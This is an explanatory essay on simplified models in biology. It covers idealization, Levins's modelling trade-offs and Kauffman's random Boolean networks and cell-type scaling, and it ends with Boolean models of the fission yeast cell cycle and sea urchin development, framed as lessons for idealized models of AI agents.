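# Simplified Models in Biology and Their Lessons for Idealized Models of AI Agents

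## What is a simplified model, and when has one succeeded?

A simplified model in biology is a description of a living system, usually a set of equations or a computer program, that deliberately leaves out much of the system's detail. Biologists have modelled genes as on/off switches, nerve cells as leaky electrical circuits, microbes as growth maximizers and animals as foragers that waste no effort. All of these descriptions are false, yet some have predicted measurements well. People who forecast the behaviour of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also use a simplified model, an agent with stable goals that always picks the best available means to them. Biologists have used simplified models for roughly a century, and their successes and failures give some idea of what to expect from the agent model.

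Most of the biological models concern gene expression, the firing of neurons or natural selection. A cell expresses a gene, which is a stretch of DNA, when it copies that stretch into RNA and, usually, builds a protein from the copy. Nearly every cell in a body carries the same genes, so a liver cell differs from a skin cell mainly in which ones it expresses. A neuron, or nerve cell, keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons raise or lower the voltage, and when it rises past a certain level the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse along its length that passes a signal to the cells it connects to. Natural selection is the change that follows when individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) finds that the usual short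 definitions share this core of variation, heredity and differences in fitness (roughly, reproductive success).

### Abstraction and idealization

A complete model is not feasible. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the ecologist Levins (1966) estimated that a complete model of a community of interacting species would need perhaps 100 simultaneous differential equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would take a lifetime each to measure. The computers of the day could not have solved the equations. Computers have improved since, but Levins also argued that nobody would understand the solution even if the equations could be solved.

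*Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology* (Godfrey-Smith, 2006) distinguishes two kinds of simplification. An abstraction leaves details out, but the remaining description is true. An idealization gives the system a feature that it plainly lacks, for the sake of simplicity. The simplest models of evolution contain both. A geneticist abstracts by describing a population only in terms of how common each variant of one gene is. This leaves out the animals' legs and ages but implies nothing false about them. The geneticist idealizes by then supposing that the population is infinitely large. Chance cannot make a variant more or less common in an infinite population, so the equations can omit that source of change.

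It is harder to leave something out without saying something false in mathematics than in prose. A written description can simply not mention friction, but an equation without a friction term describes a world where friction is zero. As Godfrey-Smith points out, what modellers describe as an omission is therefore often a falsehood.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists fully rational agents beside frictionless planes as well-known idealizations. It reports the philosopher Ronald Laymon's view that a conclusion about an ideal system carries over to real ones if they behave more and more like the ideal system as they come closer to it. For example, a puck slides farther on smoother ice, so the frictionless case is informative about good ice. Sometimes, though, behaviour at the limit differs from the behaviour of systems short of it, and then the ideal case misleads.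 It also matters whether a modeller can put the missing detail back later. *Deidealization* disputes philosophers' usual assumption that the detail can simply be put back, arguing that models are much less flexible than that assumes and that making one more realistic takes fresh invention.

A simplified model's success can lead to mistakes. Godfrey-Smith warns against concluding that whatever the model leaves out does not exist, and against mistaking a summary for a mechanism. Critics have accused some biologists of making the second mistake with heritability, by treating a statistic about variation across a population as a cause at work inside each organism.

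### What a modeller gives up

Levins's essay is best known for arguing that a modeller cannot maximize generality (covering many systems), realism (assumptions that match the causes at work) and precision (exact numbers) all at once. He sorted his colleagues by which of the three they gave up. Many fishery biologists gave up generality. They measured the few quantities that govern one species over a short period and got testable numbers for that situation alone. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism. They wrote exact predator-prey equations that left out time lags and the effect of crowding, hoping the errors would cancel. Levins himself gave up precision. His curves show only whether a quantity rises or falls, and his predictions are inequalities, such as that one kind of species will tolerate a wider range of conditions than another.

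On this view, whether a simplification is legitimate depends partly on the question. The founders of population genetics knowingly made a false assumption, that the environment is constant. They wanted to find out whether weak selection could account for evolutionary change. The assumption suited that question because an advantage that varies between 0.1% and 1% has an effect between those of the two constant values. By 1966 biologists were studying environmental change itself, and the same assumption would have removed what they wanted to understand.

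How can anyone tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the false assumptions? Levins proposed attacking one problem with several models that are false in different ways and trusting what they agree on. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. He showed that three dissimilar models all lead to the conclusion that uncertain environments favour species with broad tolerances. For contrast he took the claim that a high growth rate leads to a smaller average population. It comes from the standard equation for growth in a limited habitat,

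dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K,

where x is the population, r its intrinsic growth rate and K the number that the habitat can support. The claim depends on a side effect of the algebra: a large r speeds up growth when the population is below K, but it also speeds up the crash when the population is above K. Now subtract a term px for deaths from outside predators. The population settles at K(1 − p/r), which is larger when r is larger, and the conclusion has reversed.

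The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober object that this trade-off is not necessary, because in some cases a modeller cannot vary generality, realism and precision independently. *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2022) defends Levins against them. Whoever is right, a modeller who set out to predict only the direction of a change has not failed if the exact number is wrong.

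### How a false model can help

The philosopher Wimsatt, in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories*, makes a bolder claim: the falsity of a model can be what makes it useful. His main case is the mapping of genes in fruit flies. Genes sit in a line along chromosomes, which come in pairs, and the two members of a pair swap segments before they go into eggs or sperm. The farther apart two genes lie, the more often a swap separates them, so geneticists in Thomas Hunt Morgan's group used the frequency of separation to measure distance. One map unit is the distance at which swaps separate two genes 1% of the time. Over long stretches the measure runs low, because a second swap can put the two genes back together. In 1919 J. B. S. Haldane derived the relation that should hold if swaps happen at random and independently of one another:

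R = ½(1 − e^(−2D)).

Here R is the observed frequency of separation, and D is the distance in hundreds of map units. R roughly equals D for genes that are close together and levels off at 50% for genes that are very far apart.

Real flies depart from this curve systematically. At 23 map units the formula gives a frequency of about 18%, but in Hermann Muller's data the frequency still roughly equalled the distance. Morgan's group already suspected that this was because one swap hinders another nearby, an effect they named interference. Wimsatt notes that the formula bends away from a straight line at about 5 units, while the data do so at about 23. Because the formula leaves out interference, the difference of 18 or 19 units is a rough estimate of how far interference reaches.

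William Castle, a critic of Morgan's group, wanted a model without double swaps or interference. He assumed that the distance between two genes was proportional to how often they were separated, cut wires to those lengths and joined them into a three-dimensional figure. Muller rebuilt the figure from the distances between near neighbours and measured the distance between the two outermost genes. It was 49.3, while the observed value was 41.6. Bending the figure to correct that distance made the shorter ones wrong.

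Both models were false, but Wimsatt argues that Haldane's was easier to correct. Haldane had derived his formula from a picture of how chromosomes behave, so when it failed to match the data, a geneticist could identify the faulty assumption, that swaps are independent, and replace it. Wimsatt grants that some false models are so wrong, or have faults so hard to locate, that "we are better off looking elsewhere."

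### Fit, prediction, explanation and derivation

People mean different things when they say that a model "works". The least demanding is that it fits data already in hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls this accommodation, and reserves the word prediction, in its older sense, for consequences that nobody had verified when the theorist built the theory. Hitchcock and Sober argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that the distinction matters mainly because of overfitting. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through any ten points, measurement errors included, and then miss the eleventh badly. Wimsatt sees a similar danger in evolutionary models that assume organisms do the best thing possible. A modeller can often find settings that make such a model fit, and seldom checks whether those settings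 occur in nature.

Predicting new data is a stricter test, but a model can pass it without explaining anything. Krakauer, Collins and colleagues (2011) wrote in *The challenges and scope of theoretical biology* that machine learning had been extremely successful at prediction but had mostly given no insight into what the programs had learned. On one influential account, explaining something means showing what would have happened if its causes had been different, and a model can do that without any data. Gunawardena (2014), in *Models in biology*, describes a model of how compartments inside a cell stay distinct although they constantly exchange material. Two compartments start out identical, but they become different and stay different if the proteins that direct the exchange have strong enough preferences for one or the other type of packaging. The model identifies a cause that would be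 enough to keep compartments distinct, but only experiments can show whether real cells work that way.

A simplified model can also be judged by whether the modeller has correctly derived what its assumptions imply. Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues (2014), in *Not Just a Theory*, argue that such a derivation can test an idea as severely as a good experiment. For years biologists assumed that animals which stay near their birthplace would evolve to help their neighbours indiscriminately, since the neighbours are mostly relatives. A simple mathematical model by Peter Taylor showed that staying put is not enough, because competition between relatives exactly cancels the benefit of having them close by.

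A correctly derived model can still be wrong about nature. Gunawardena describes a model as a logical machine. Anyone who accepts its assumptions must accept its conclusions, so any dispute should be about the assumptions. In biology these are often guesses. He quotes the pharmacologist James Black, for whom models were "accurate descriptions of our pathetic thinking about nature." Servedio and colleagues add that when data contradict a correctly derived result, the assumptions do not hold in that system, but the mathematics remains valid. The same is true of the expected-utility theorems behind many models of AI agents.

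### Typical systems, optimal systems and as-if maximizers

A model may describe one particular system, such as the genes that control division in yeast, or a typical member of a large class. Krakauer and colleagues call these tactical and strategic models, terms they borrow from the ecologist Robert May. One contrary measurement can refute a model of yeast, but it barely weakens a claim about what gene networks are generally like, which has to be tested on many networks. This also makes the general claim easier to defend against contrary evidence.

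Models also differ in what they describe. A model of mechanism describes parts and how they act on one another. An optimality model predicts behaviour without describing parts, by working out what would maximize some quantity, called the currency, under stated limits. Wimsatt gives a small example that explains why no species needs three sexes to produce offspring. Suppose an animal has an even chance of meeting a fertile individual while it can breed. With two equally common sexes, its chance of meeting a suitable mate is 1 in 4. If there were three sexes and it needed a partner of each of the other two, the chance would be 1 in 36, and with four sexes it would be 1 in 512. But by the same reasoning, animals that need no mate do better still. Most animals do need one, so the currency must leave out something that matters. The argument also shows only that two sexes would do better than three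 if they arose, not that they would arise. Levins was similarly cautious about his own optimality models, and claimed only that populations would differ in the direction of their optima.

An organism that fits an optimality model is called an as-if maximizer because it behaves as if it were maximizing some quantity, whether or not it computes or represents that quantity. A soap film on a wire loop similarly settles into the shape with the least area without calculating anything. For agents that choose, the quantity is usually utility. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. An agent can have one only if its preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. If it preferred C to A instead, A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible.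 Even when a utility function exists, it may be only an observer's summary of the agent's choices, which could be mistaken for the mechanism that produces them.

To judge how well any of these models has done, we need to know what its makers predicted in advance, what they adjusted afterwards, and whether a cruder model would have done as well. Palaeontologists have generated family trees in which chance alone decides when a lineage splits or dies out, and the results look much like trees from the fossil record. Reproducing the same shapes is therefore weak evidence for a theory of selection among lineages, although Wimsatt cautions that the resemblance does not show that selection was absent. We also need to know the conditions under which the model fails. Haldane's formula holds for genes that lie close together but fails at intermediate distances, and geneticists could keep using it because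 they knew where it failed.

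## Why did random gene networks seem to predict the number of cell types?

In 1969 biologists knew almost nothing about which genes control which, so Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, modelled a cell's whole gene network by connecting the genes at random. He hoped that real networks might also have the properties shared by nearly all random ones. The number of stable behaviours in his networks grew roughly as the square root of the number of genes, and the number of cell types in living organisms appeared to do the same. Nobody proved the computer result wrong for more than thirty years, and by then the biological data no longer supported the square-root relationship either.

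Kauffman started from an idea of the biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod, who had asked how cells with identical genes can differ. In 1963 they described a circuit of two genes, A and B, each of which switches the other off. The same genes can therefore keep up either of two stable patterns of activity, with A on and B off or with B on and A off, and each pattern could be a kind of cell. Kauffman's *Metabolic stability and epigenesis in randomly constructed genetic nets* extended this idea to networks of any size.

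### The model, step by step

The model is a Boolean network, in which each gene is on or off and a logical rule updates it from the states of other genes. Each of the N genes gets K genes, picked at random, as its inputs. It also gets a random rule, which is a table listing whether the gene will be on or off at the next step for each combination of its inputs. Two inputs have four combinations, so there are 16 possible rules. One is AND (on only if both inputs are on), and two ignore the inputs altogether. The wiring and the rules then stay fixed. The network begins in a chosen starting state, and all the genes update simultaneously at each step.

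A network of N genes has 2^N possible states, and each state has exactly one successor. The network must eventually return to a state it has already visited, and from then on it repeats itself. The state or cycle of states it repeats is called an attractor, and all the starting states that lead to it make up its basin. Kauffman took each attractor to be a cell type.

Three genes are enough to show how this works. Suppose A copies B, B copies A, and C turns on if A and B were both on one step earlier. The eight possible starting states, written in the order ABC, fall into the following groups.

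| Attractor | Starting states that lead to it |
|---|---|
| 000, a fixed point | 000, 001 |
| 111, a fixed point | 110, 111 |
| 100 and 010 in alternation | 100, 010, 101, 011 |

On Kauffman's reading this tiny organism has three cell types. In one of them A and B swap values for ever.

The behaviour of larger networks depends heavily on K. Suppose something flips one gene. On average K other genes take that gene as an input, and under a random rule a changed input changes the output half the time, so the flip alters about K/2 genes at the next step. If K is 1, disturbances die out. If K is 3 or more, they spread. At K = 2 each change causes one further change on average, which puts the network on the border between order and chaos, and a network on that border is called critical. (If the rules have a bias, so that a fraction p of their entries are "on", the condition for criticality becomes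 2Kp(1 − p) = 1.)

Strongly chaotic networks could not be cells because their cycles are too long. If every gene in a network of N genes takes input from all the others, a typical cycle has about 2^(N/2) states. With only 200 genes and a microsecond per step, one cycle would last some three million times the age of the universe. In Kauffman's simulations of critical networks, cycle length and the number of attractors both grew as √N, so a network of 100,000 genes would have a few hundred attractors, each a few hundred states long. Bornholdt and Kauffman (2019), in *Ensembles, Dynamics, and Cell Types*, add that when a single gene is flipped, a critical network returns to the same attractor about 90% of the time and otherwise moves to one of only a few others. Real cells also resist most disturbances, and each type can turn directly into only a few others.

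Nobody could count genes in 1969, so Kauffman compared the number of cell types in various organisms with the amount of DNA per cell. The agreement with the model seemed remarkable. Physicists knew of systems that obey the same scaling laws near a transition whatever they are made of, and *Random Boolean Networks* (Drossel, 2007) recounts that the same now seemed to hold for cells. But the data fit less closely than the name "square-root law" suggests. By Bornholdt and Kauffman's account, the original data had an exponent of about 0.67. At that exponent, ten times the DNA corresponds to 4.7 times as many cell types, compared with 3.2 times for a square root.

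### How the square-root law fell

Nobody can inspect all 2^N states of a large network, so Kauffman started each simulated network from at most 200 random states and counted the different attractors it reached. This method finds attractors with large basins but tends to miss the rest. If one starting state in a million leads to a particular attractor, 200 tries have a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding it.

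In *Stability of the Kauffman Model* (2001), Bilke and Sjunnesson counted attractors in small networks without sampling. Their program removed the genes that settle permanently on or off, then examined every state of the remaining genes. For networks of up to 32 genes, the number of attractors grew in proportion to the number of genes.

Even that was too slow. Samuelsson and Troein (2003), in *The Number of Attractors in Kauffman Networks*, proved that in critical K = 2 networks the average number of attractors grows faster than any power of N. The fixed points are not responsible. In a random network each gene has an even chance of keeping its present value, so a given state is a fixed point with probability 1/2^N, and since there are 2^N states, the average is one fixed point per network, whatever its size. The growth comes from cycles. During a cycle of length L, each gene runs through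 a pattern of L on/off values. Samuelsson and Troein counted the ways of assigning patterns to genes so that every gene's rule turns the patterns of its inputs into its own. For large N, the average number of cycles of length L grows as

N^((H − 1)/3),

where H is the number of different patterns of that length. (Patterns count as the same if they differ only in their starting point or in having on and off swapped.) If L is a prime number above 2, H − 1 equals (2^(L−1) − 1)/L. Cycles of length 5 therefore multiply in proportion to N, those of length 7 as N³, and those of length 11 as N³¹. Whatever power of N anyone proposes, some cycle length outgrows it.

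Samuelsson and Troein also reproduced the old mistake, which was to sample too few starting states. With 100 random starts per network, the number of attractors they found followed √N very closely. As they added more starts, the curve kept getting steeper, up to 100,000 starts.

Fink and Sheldon (2023), in *Number of attractors in the critical Kauffman model is exponential*, proved that the mean number of attractors in critical networks with K = 1 grows as (2/√e)^N, or about 1.213^N. Each gene in these networks has a single input, and the rules that matter are "copy" and "invert". Tracing any gene back through its inputs always leads to a loop, and the genes in the loops determine the states of the rest. If m genes lie in loops, those genes have 2^m joint states, so the network has at most 2^m attractors. The average of m is only about √N, but the average of 2^m is much larger than 2^√N because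 a few rare networks have a sizeable share of their genes in loops and contribute enormous numbers of attractors.

Exponential growth is still only a plausible conjecture for K = 2. *On the number of attractors in random Boolean networks* (Drossel, 2005) showed that in a large critical K = 2 network, only about N^(2/3) of the genes ever change once the network has settled. Most of these have one input that changes and one that is stuck, so the active part is much like a K = 1 network.

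Because rare networks dominate the average, it was probably never the right thing to compare with an organism. Bavisetty, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation theory governs attractors of critical Boolean networks with connectivity one*, found the same problem in the lengths of cycles. Independent loops of 4 and 3 genes can together take 12 updates to repeat, the least common multiple of 4 and 3, or 24 if some of the copying is inverted. Long cycles therefore need many loops whose lengths share few factors, which few networks have. As N grows, those few networks raise the mean cycle length far above the typical one, and a random sample of networks will probably contain none of them. A simulation can therefore miss both attractors within a network and the networks that determine the average.

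The biological data behind the match were wrong for a simpler reason. Researchers who sequenced whole genomes found that the number of genes is not proportional to the mass of DNA, since a species can carry a great deal of DNA that codes for no protein. They also found that complex organisms have far fewer genes than their DNA had suggested. Drossel concluded in 2007 that "the biological data and the computer simulation data are both incorrect."

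### Does the law return without a common clock?

Bornholdt and Kauffman accept the proof but deny that it matters for cells. They argue that if most attractors have basins so small that three decades of simulation missed them, a cell would hardly stay in one, because it is full of random molecular noise. They also object to the idealization of simultaneous updating, since no clock makes all the genes in a cell change at the same instant.

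The three-gene network illustrates their point. Suppose it starts in state 100, which is part of the cycle, but one randomly chosen gene updates at a time. If A updates first, it copies B and turns off, and the network stays at 000. If B updates first, it copies A and turns on, then C turns on too, and the network reaches 111. Updating C first changes nothing. The network also leaves the cycle if it starts in 010, the cycle's other state. The cycle existed only because A and B swapped values simultaneously, and without it the organism has two cell types instead of three.

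Two papers from 2005 suggested that this happens on a large scale. Greil and Drossel, in *The dynamics of critical Kauffman networks under asynchronous stochastic update*, showed that when randomly chosen nodes update one at a time, the number of attractors in critical K = 2 networks grows only as a power of N. Klemm and Bornholdt, in *Stable and unstable attractors in Boolean networks*, separated attractors that survive small shifts in timing from those that do not. The stable attractors had larger basins, and their number grew more slowly than N. Bornholdt and Kauffman take both results as support for the original √N scaling.

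A direct count of attractors, however, gives a power law with a smaller exponent than the square root's 0.5. In *Parity and time-reversal elucidate both decision-making in empirical models and attractor scaling* (2020), Rozum, Gómez Tejeda Zañudo and colleagues presented an algorithm that finds the attractors of large networks without searching all their states. They applied it to more than 10,000 random critical K = 2 networks of up to 4,096 genes, updating one gene at a time, and got an exact count for over 96% of them. The number of attractors grew as the number of genes to the power 0.12 ± 0.05. When they assumed the highest possible count for the remaining networks, the exponent rose only to 0.20. Networks of about 4,000 genes had about 4 attractors on average, compared with 63 under the square-root law.

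So realistic timing does prevent the number of attractors in Kauffman's networks from exploding, but it leaves too few of them. One-at-a-time updating is also not always more realistic. Park, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Models of Cell Processes are Far from the Edge of Chaos*, describe models of real cells, including one of the cell cycle, in which one-at-a-time updating destroys oscillations that the cells have.

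### The exponents and the 81,000 genes

Bornholdt and Kauffman also updated the comparison with nature. By one estimate, the number of genes that regulate other genes grows as the total number of genes to the power 1.26. If the number of attractors grows as the square root of the number of regulatory genes, the number of cell types should grow as the total number of genes to the power 0.5 × 1.26 = 0.63. In newer data, the number of cell types grows as the amount of DNA per cell to the power 0.88. They consider the two exponents close enough to justify further work, and they think it is significant that the data follow a power law at all.

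The gap between the predicted exponent of 0.63 and the reported 0.88 is larger than it looks, because a thousandfold increase in DNA per cell gives 78 times as many cell types with the first and 437 times as many with the second. The 0.88 comes without error bars, and in a 2018 talk, *Ensembles, Dynamics and Cell Types*, Kauffman said that the data covered 11 phyla (the broadest groups of animals, plants and so on). The comparison also uses the amount of DNA as a stand-in for the number of genes again, since the 1.26 refers to numbers of genes and the 0.88 to amounts of DNA. Bornholdt and Kauffman defend this by arguing that most DNA now seems to have some function, but that claim is disputed. If the measured 0.12 replaces the assumed 0.5, the predicted exponent drops to 0.15, and a thousandfold increase in DNA would give less than three times as many cell types.

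They also make a bolder claim about humans. With 81,000 functional genes, the theory predicts 285 cell types, the square root of 81,000, which is roughly the number biologists have counted. But Rozum and colleagues put the human genome at about 20,000 genes, which would predict only 141 cell types. Reaching 81,000 requires including a great many stretches of DNA whose RNA never becomes protein. The argument about exponents was based only on regulatory genes, which are a fraction of the 20,000. Nothing in the theory determines which of these numbers is N, so a match to one organism means little. Extending the curve that Rozum and colleagues fitted gives about five attractors for 20,000 genes and about six for 81,000.

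Rozum and colleagues do not conclude that Boolean networks are useless for explaining the number of cell types. Real networks might depend on coordinated timing, their rules might differ from random ones in ways that affect the number of attractors, or evolution might have added attractors because organisms with more cell types did better. Any of these would mean that the number of cell types depends on how real networks differ from random ones, whereas random wiring was central to the 1969 model.

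The idea that cell types are attractors has held up much better. In an experiment that Bornholdt and Kauffman describe, Huang and collaborators used two different chemical treatments to turn cells of a human leukaemia line into a type of white blood cell, and tracked the activity of thousands of genes. The two groups of cells had quite different patterns of gene activity halfway through, but the same pattern by the end. In another experiment, 16 approved drugs out of 1,500 each made breast cancer cells mature and stop dividing, again by different routes to the same pattern. One would expect this if the mature cell is an attractor with a large basin. Any network with several stable states would behave this way, though, so the experiments support Jacob and Monod's idea without favouring random wiring or the square root.

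### Are real gene networks critical?

Kauffman's predictions were about critical networks, so it matters whether real networks are critical. The usual test is to flip one gene, run the network for one step, and count how many genes differ from what they would have been. The average over all genes and states is called the Derrida coefficient. A value below 1 indicates order, and a value above 1 indicates chaos. In the three-gene network, flipping A always changes B at the next step and changes C half the time, for an average of 1.5 changes. Flipping B also causes 1.5 changes on average, and flipping C causes none. The average over the three genes is 1, so the network is critical by this measure.

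By 2018 researchers had used experiments to build Boolean models of many particular gene networks, including some in yeast and sea urchins. Daniels and colleagues examined 67 of these models that year and found almost all of them critical, according to Bornholdt and Kauffman. Experiments on living yeast also gave evidence of criticality. When experimenters deleted single genes, the number of other genes whose activity changed roughly followed the distribution that the theory gives for critical networks. A later analysis of 1,200 deletions put yeast slightly on the ordered side, at 0.89.

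Park and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from 72 such models. All but 9 of the models contain source nodes, which stand for conditions outside the network, such as the presence of a hormone. Nothing in the model acts on a source node, so if someone flips it, it stays flipped, and the disturbance can never shrink below one node. Source nodes are rare in random networks, but the 72 models had about five on average. When Park and colleagues flipped every kind of node, the coefficients clustered around 1, as in the earlier work. When they flipped only nodes that the network itself controls, most of the coefficients fell well below 1. In a model of bacteria in the gut, the coefficient dropped from about 1 to 0.39. They also found that most disturbances died out over the long run, and that those that persisted often had little effect on the cell's overall behaviour.

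The two groups agree on the measurement but disagree about what counts as a disturbance. Park and colleagues' definition seems better for testing whether a network damps its own errors, because a cell that responds to a hormone is not making an error. Their result does not cover whole cells, since each model describes one small part of a cell in isolation, and they acknowledge that criticality might arise when ordered parts interact.

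Random rules would make many of these networks chaotic, since their genes often have more than two inputs. The model with the highest coefficient in Park and colleagues' collection, of cell division in the plant *Arabidopsis*, has 4.7 inputs per gene. Unbiased random rules would give it a coefficient of about 2.4, but the actual value is a little over 1.2. Canalization probably explains much of why these networks are so orderly. A rule is canalizing if one input, at one of its two values, determines the outcome whatever the other inputs are. Gene C in the example follows such a rule, because if A is off, C will be off regardless of B. In a nested canalizing rule, if the first input does not determine the outcome, a second one can, and so on down to the last. Kadelka (2025) reports in *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* that published models consist almost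 entirely of canalizing rules, many of them nested. Canalizing rules are very rare among random rules with many inputs.

Canalization limits the spread of disturbances because most inputs do not matter most of the time. A gene that needs all four of its inputs on responds to a change in any one of them only when the other three are on, or one time in eight. Theorists had calculated that networks with random nested canalizing rules have a Derrida coefficient of exactly 1, however many inputs each gene has, which seemed to explain why cells would be critical. Ghosh and Kadelka (2026), in *Uniform sampling of canalizing Boolean functions reveals hidden biases*, showed that this value resulted from how people generated the rules. The standard method picks the parts of a rule at random, and some rules can be built from many more combinations of parts than others. All-or-nothing rules like the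 one above are the least sensitive. With four inputs, they make up 1 in 23 of the nested canalizing rules, but the standard method produces them a quarter of the time. When every rule is equally likely, the coefficient rises with the number of inputs towards 1.183, which is on the chaotic side.

Canalization alone does not make a network critical or ordered. Ghosh and Kadelka re-examined 122 published models and found that they are biased even more strongly toward the least sensitive canalizing rules than biologists had thought, so real gene networks are further from random than the old comparison suggested. Part of that difference may come from the modellers. Kadelka points out that some assume nested canalizing rules to narrow down the possibilities when they infer a network from limited data.

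## When do on/off models of particular gene networks predict real cells?

In 1969, Kauffman had to connect the genes in his model at random. Biologists have since worked out the real connections in a few small networks by experiment, and modellers have built Boolean networks from them. The best of these models reproduce the order in which genes and proteins switch on and off, and often predict whether a mutant will live. They tend to fail when the outcome depends on how much of a protein a cell has. Reproducing the right order is also weak evidence that a model has the right connections.

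### Fission yeast as ten switches

Fission yeast is a single-celled fungus. It grows (a phase called G1), copies its DNA (S), pauses (G2), then separates its chromosomes and divides (M, for mitosis). The new cells stay in G1 until they are large enough to start again.

Davidich and Bornholdt (2008), in *Boolean Network Model Predicts Cell Cycle Sequence of Fission Yeast*, modelled the control of this cycle with ten nodes. One node stands for the signal that the cell is large enough, and the rest stand for proteins or groups of proteins. The link aᵢⱼ is +1 if node j activates node i, −1 if it inhibits it, and 0 if it does neither. At each step every node adds up the links from the nodes that are on and compares the sum with a threshold θᵢ:

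Sᵢ(t + 1) = 1 if Σⱼ aᵢⱼSⱼ(t) > θᵢ

Sᵢ(t + 1) = 0 if Σⱼ aᵢⱼSⱼ(t) < θᵢ

Sᵢ(t + 1) = Sᵢ(t) if the two are equal.

Here Sᵢ is 1 when node i is on and 0 when it is off. Most thresholds are zero. A node inhibits itself if no other node inhibits it, because cells continually break proteins down. The model contains no reaction rates, whereas the usual differential-equation models of this network need many.

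The main protein complex is Cdc2/Cdc13, an enzyme that drives the cell towards division. It has a moderate and a high level of activity, and the model gives each level its own node. Starting from a resting cell that has just grown large enough, the network goes through these states:

| Step | Phase | Nodes that are on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | size signal, Ste9, Rum1, Wee1 |
| 2 | G1 | start kinases, Ste9, Rum1, Wee1 |
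| 3 | G1/S | Wee1 |
| 4 | G2 | Cdc2/Cdc13 (moderate), Wee1 |
| 5 | G2 | Cdc2/Cdc13 (moderate), Cdc25 |
| 6 | G2/M | Cdc2/Cdc13 (moderate and high), Cdc25 |
| 7 | G2/M | Cdc2/Cdc13 (moderate and high), Cdc25, Slp1 |
| 8 | M | Slp1, Cdc25, a phosphatase |
| 9 | M | Ste9, Rum1, Wee1, the phosphatase |
| 10 | G1 | Ste9, Rum1, Wee1 |

The size signal turns on the start kinases, which shut off Ste9 and Rum1, the two proteins that were suppressing Cdc2/Cdc13. Cdc2/Cdc13 then turns on without a further signal, because the cell makes Cdc13 all the time. The complex turns off Wee1, which was limiting it to moderate activity, and turns on Cdc25, which raises it to high activity. High activity turns on Slp1, which triggers the destruction of Cdc13 and turns on a phosphatase that restores Ste9, Rum1 and Wee1, returning the cell to rest. Biologists observe this order in living cells.

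Davidich and Bornholdt then ran the network from all 1,024 possible states, and 762 of them (74%) led to the G1 resting state. In their extended 2013 model, the share was 77%. In random networks with the same mix of links, the largest attractor drew in only about 40% of states on average. The 2008 model is based almost entirely on the structure of the circuit. Davidich and Bornholdt write that nothing else enters it, but they also chose special thresholds for two nodes for biological reasons.

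### Which mutants live?

Davidich and Bornholdt (2013) present the extended model in *Boolean Network Model Predicts Knockout Mutant Phenotypes of Fission Yeast*. They simulated deleting a gene by holding its node off, and overproducing a protein by lowering its node's threshold. For strong overproduction, they also let the node activate itself. They counted a mutant as alive if the network passed through all the cell-cycle phases and came to rest in G1.

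Their table lists 32 mutants, and the model is right about all of them: 18 live and 14 die. But the table contains only the successes. The text names the failures, and the authors put the overall success rate at about three quarters of the known mutants for these proteins. Some examples of both:

| Mutant | Model | Real cell |
|---|---|---|
| Wee1 deleted | normal sequence | lives, but divides when smaller |
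| Cdc25 deleted | stops in G2 | stops in G2 and dies |
| Cdc13 deleted | stops between G1 and S | copies its DNA repeatedly without dividing, and dies |
| Rum1, Ste9 and Wee1 deleted | cycles without resting | dies |
| Rum1 and Wee1 deleted | not reproduced | divides too fast and dies |
| Cig1, Cig2 and Puc1 deleted | not reproduced | lives |

The 32 successes amount to fewer than 32 independent tests. In six, the model correctly predicts that cells survive without one or two of Cig1, Cig2 and Puc1, which are parts of the start kinases. All six follow from the single assumption that any one of the three is enough. In five more, it correctly predicts that cells die without Cdc13, and four of those cells also lack other genes. Guessing that every mutant lives would also be right for 18 of the 32.

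Some of the scoring required judgement. In one mutant, with weakened Wee1 and extra Cdc25, the network reaches the same resting state as in a healthy cell. Davidich and Bornholdt counted the mutant as dead because the network skips most of G2, so the cell would divide before it had finished copying its DNA. This reasoning is biologically sensible, but they applied it already knowing that the real cell dies.

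Even so, the model does better than one might expect from ten or so switches, and some of its results are not obvious from a list of essential genes. For example, deleting Cdc25 kills the cell unless Wee1 is deleted too, because a weak backup enzyme can substitute for Cdc25 when Wee1 is not opposing it. To reproduce this, the modellers had to add the backup by hand, as a link of strength 0.75.

### The sea urchin embryo

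*Predictive computation of genomic logic processing functions in embryonic development* (Peter, Faure and Davidson, 2012) models a larger network of about 50 regulatory genes. During the first 30 hours of a sea urchin's development, these genes divide part of the embryo into four regions. Two become gut, and the other two become skeleton, muscle and immune cells. Each gene in the model has a rule such as "A is on if B and C were on three hours ago and D was off two hours ago".

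The three hours came from an earlier calculation of how long a newly active gene takes to make enough protein to switch on the next one, based on measured rates of RNA and protein production. The model also included the regulatory proteins already present in the egg and the changing positions of the four regions, since some genes respond to signals from neighbouring cells. The program then computed which genes were on in each region at each hour.

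In his 2013 talk *Encoded Network Logic for Embryonic Development*, Davidson reported that the model was right for 130 of 132 combinations of gene and region. *The in silico metamorphosis of the best known metazoan GRN* (2012), a review on The Node, a site for developmental biologists, identifies the two errors. In the model, *bm1/2/4* came on in a region where it is normally off, and *wnt8* stayed on too long. Both genes probably have inputs that nobody has found yet.

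The model also reproduced three experimental disturbances:

- When the modellers removed a signal called Delta from the future skeleton cells, the neighbouring cells lost mesoderm genes (those for tissues such as muscle) and switched on gut genes.
- When they turned on the gene *pmar1* everywhere, the whole embryo took on the character of skeleton-forming cells.
- When they gave cells at the top of the embryo the proteins that normally mark future skeleton cells at the bottom, the surrounding cells formed rings of mesoderm and gut. Sven Hörstadius had obtained a complete second gut in 1935 by transplanting such cells.

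These are only three cases, and biologists already knew their results. *Qualitative Dynamical Modelling Can Formally Explain Mesoderm Specification and Predict Novel Developmental Phenotypes* describes a similar model of fruit fly embryos that reproduces more than twenty mutants.

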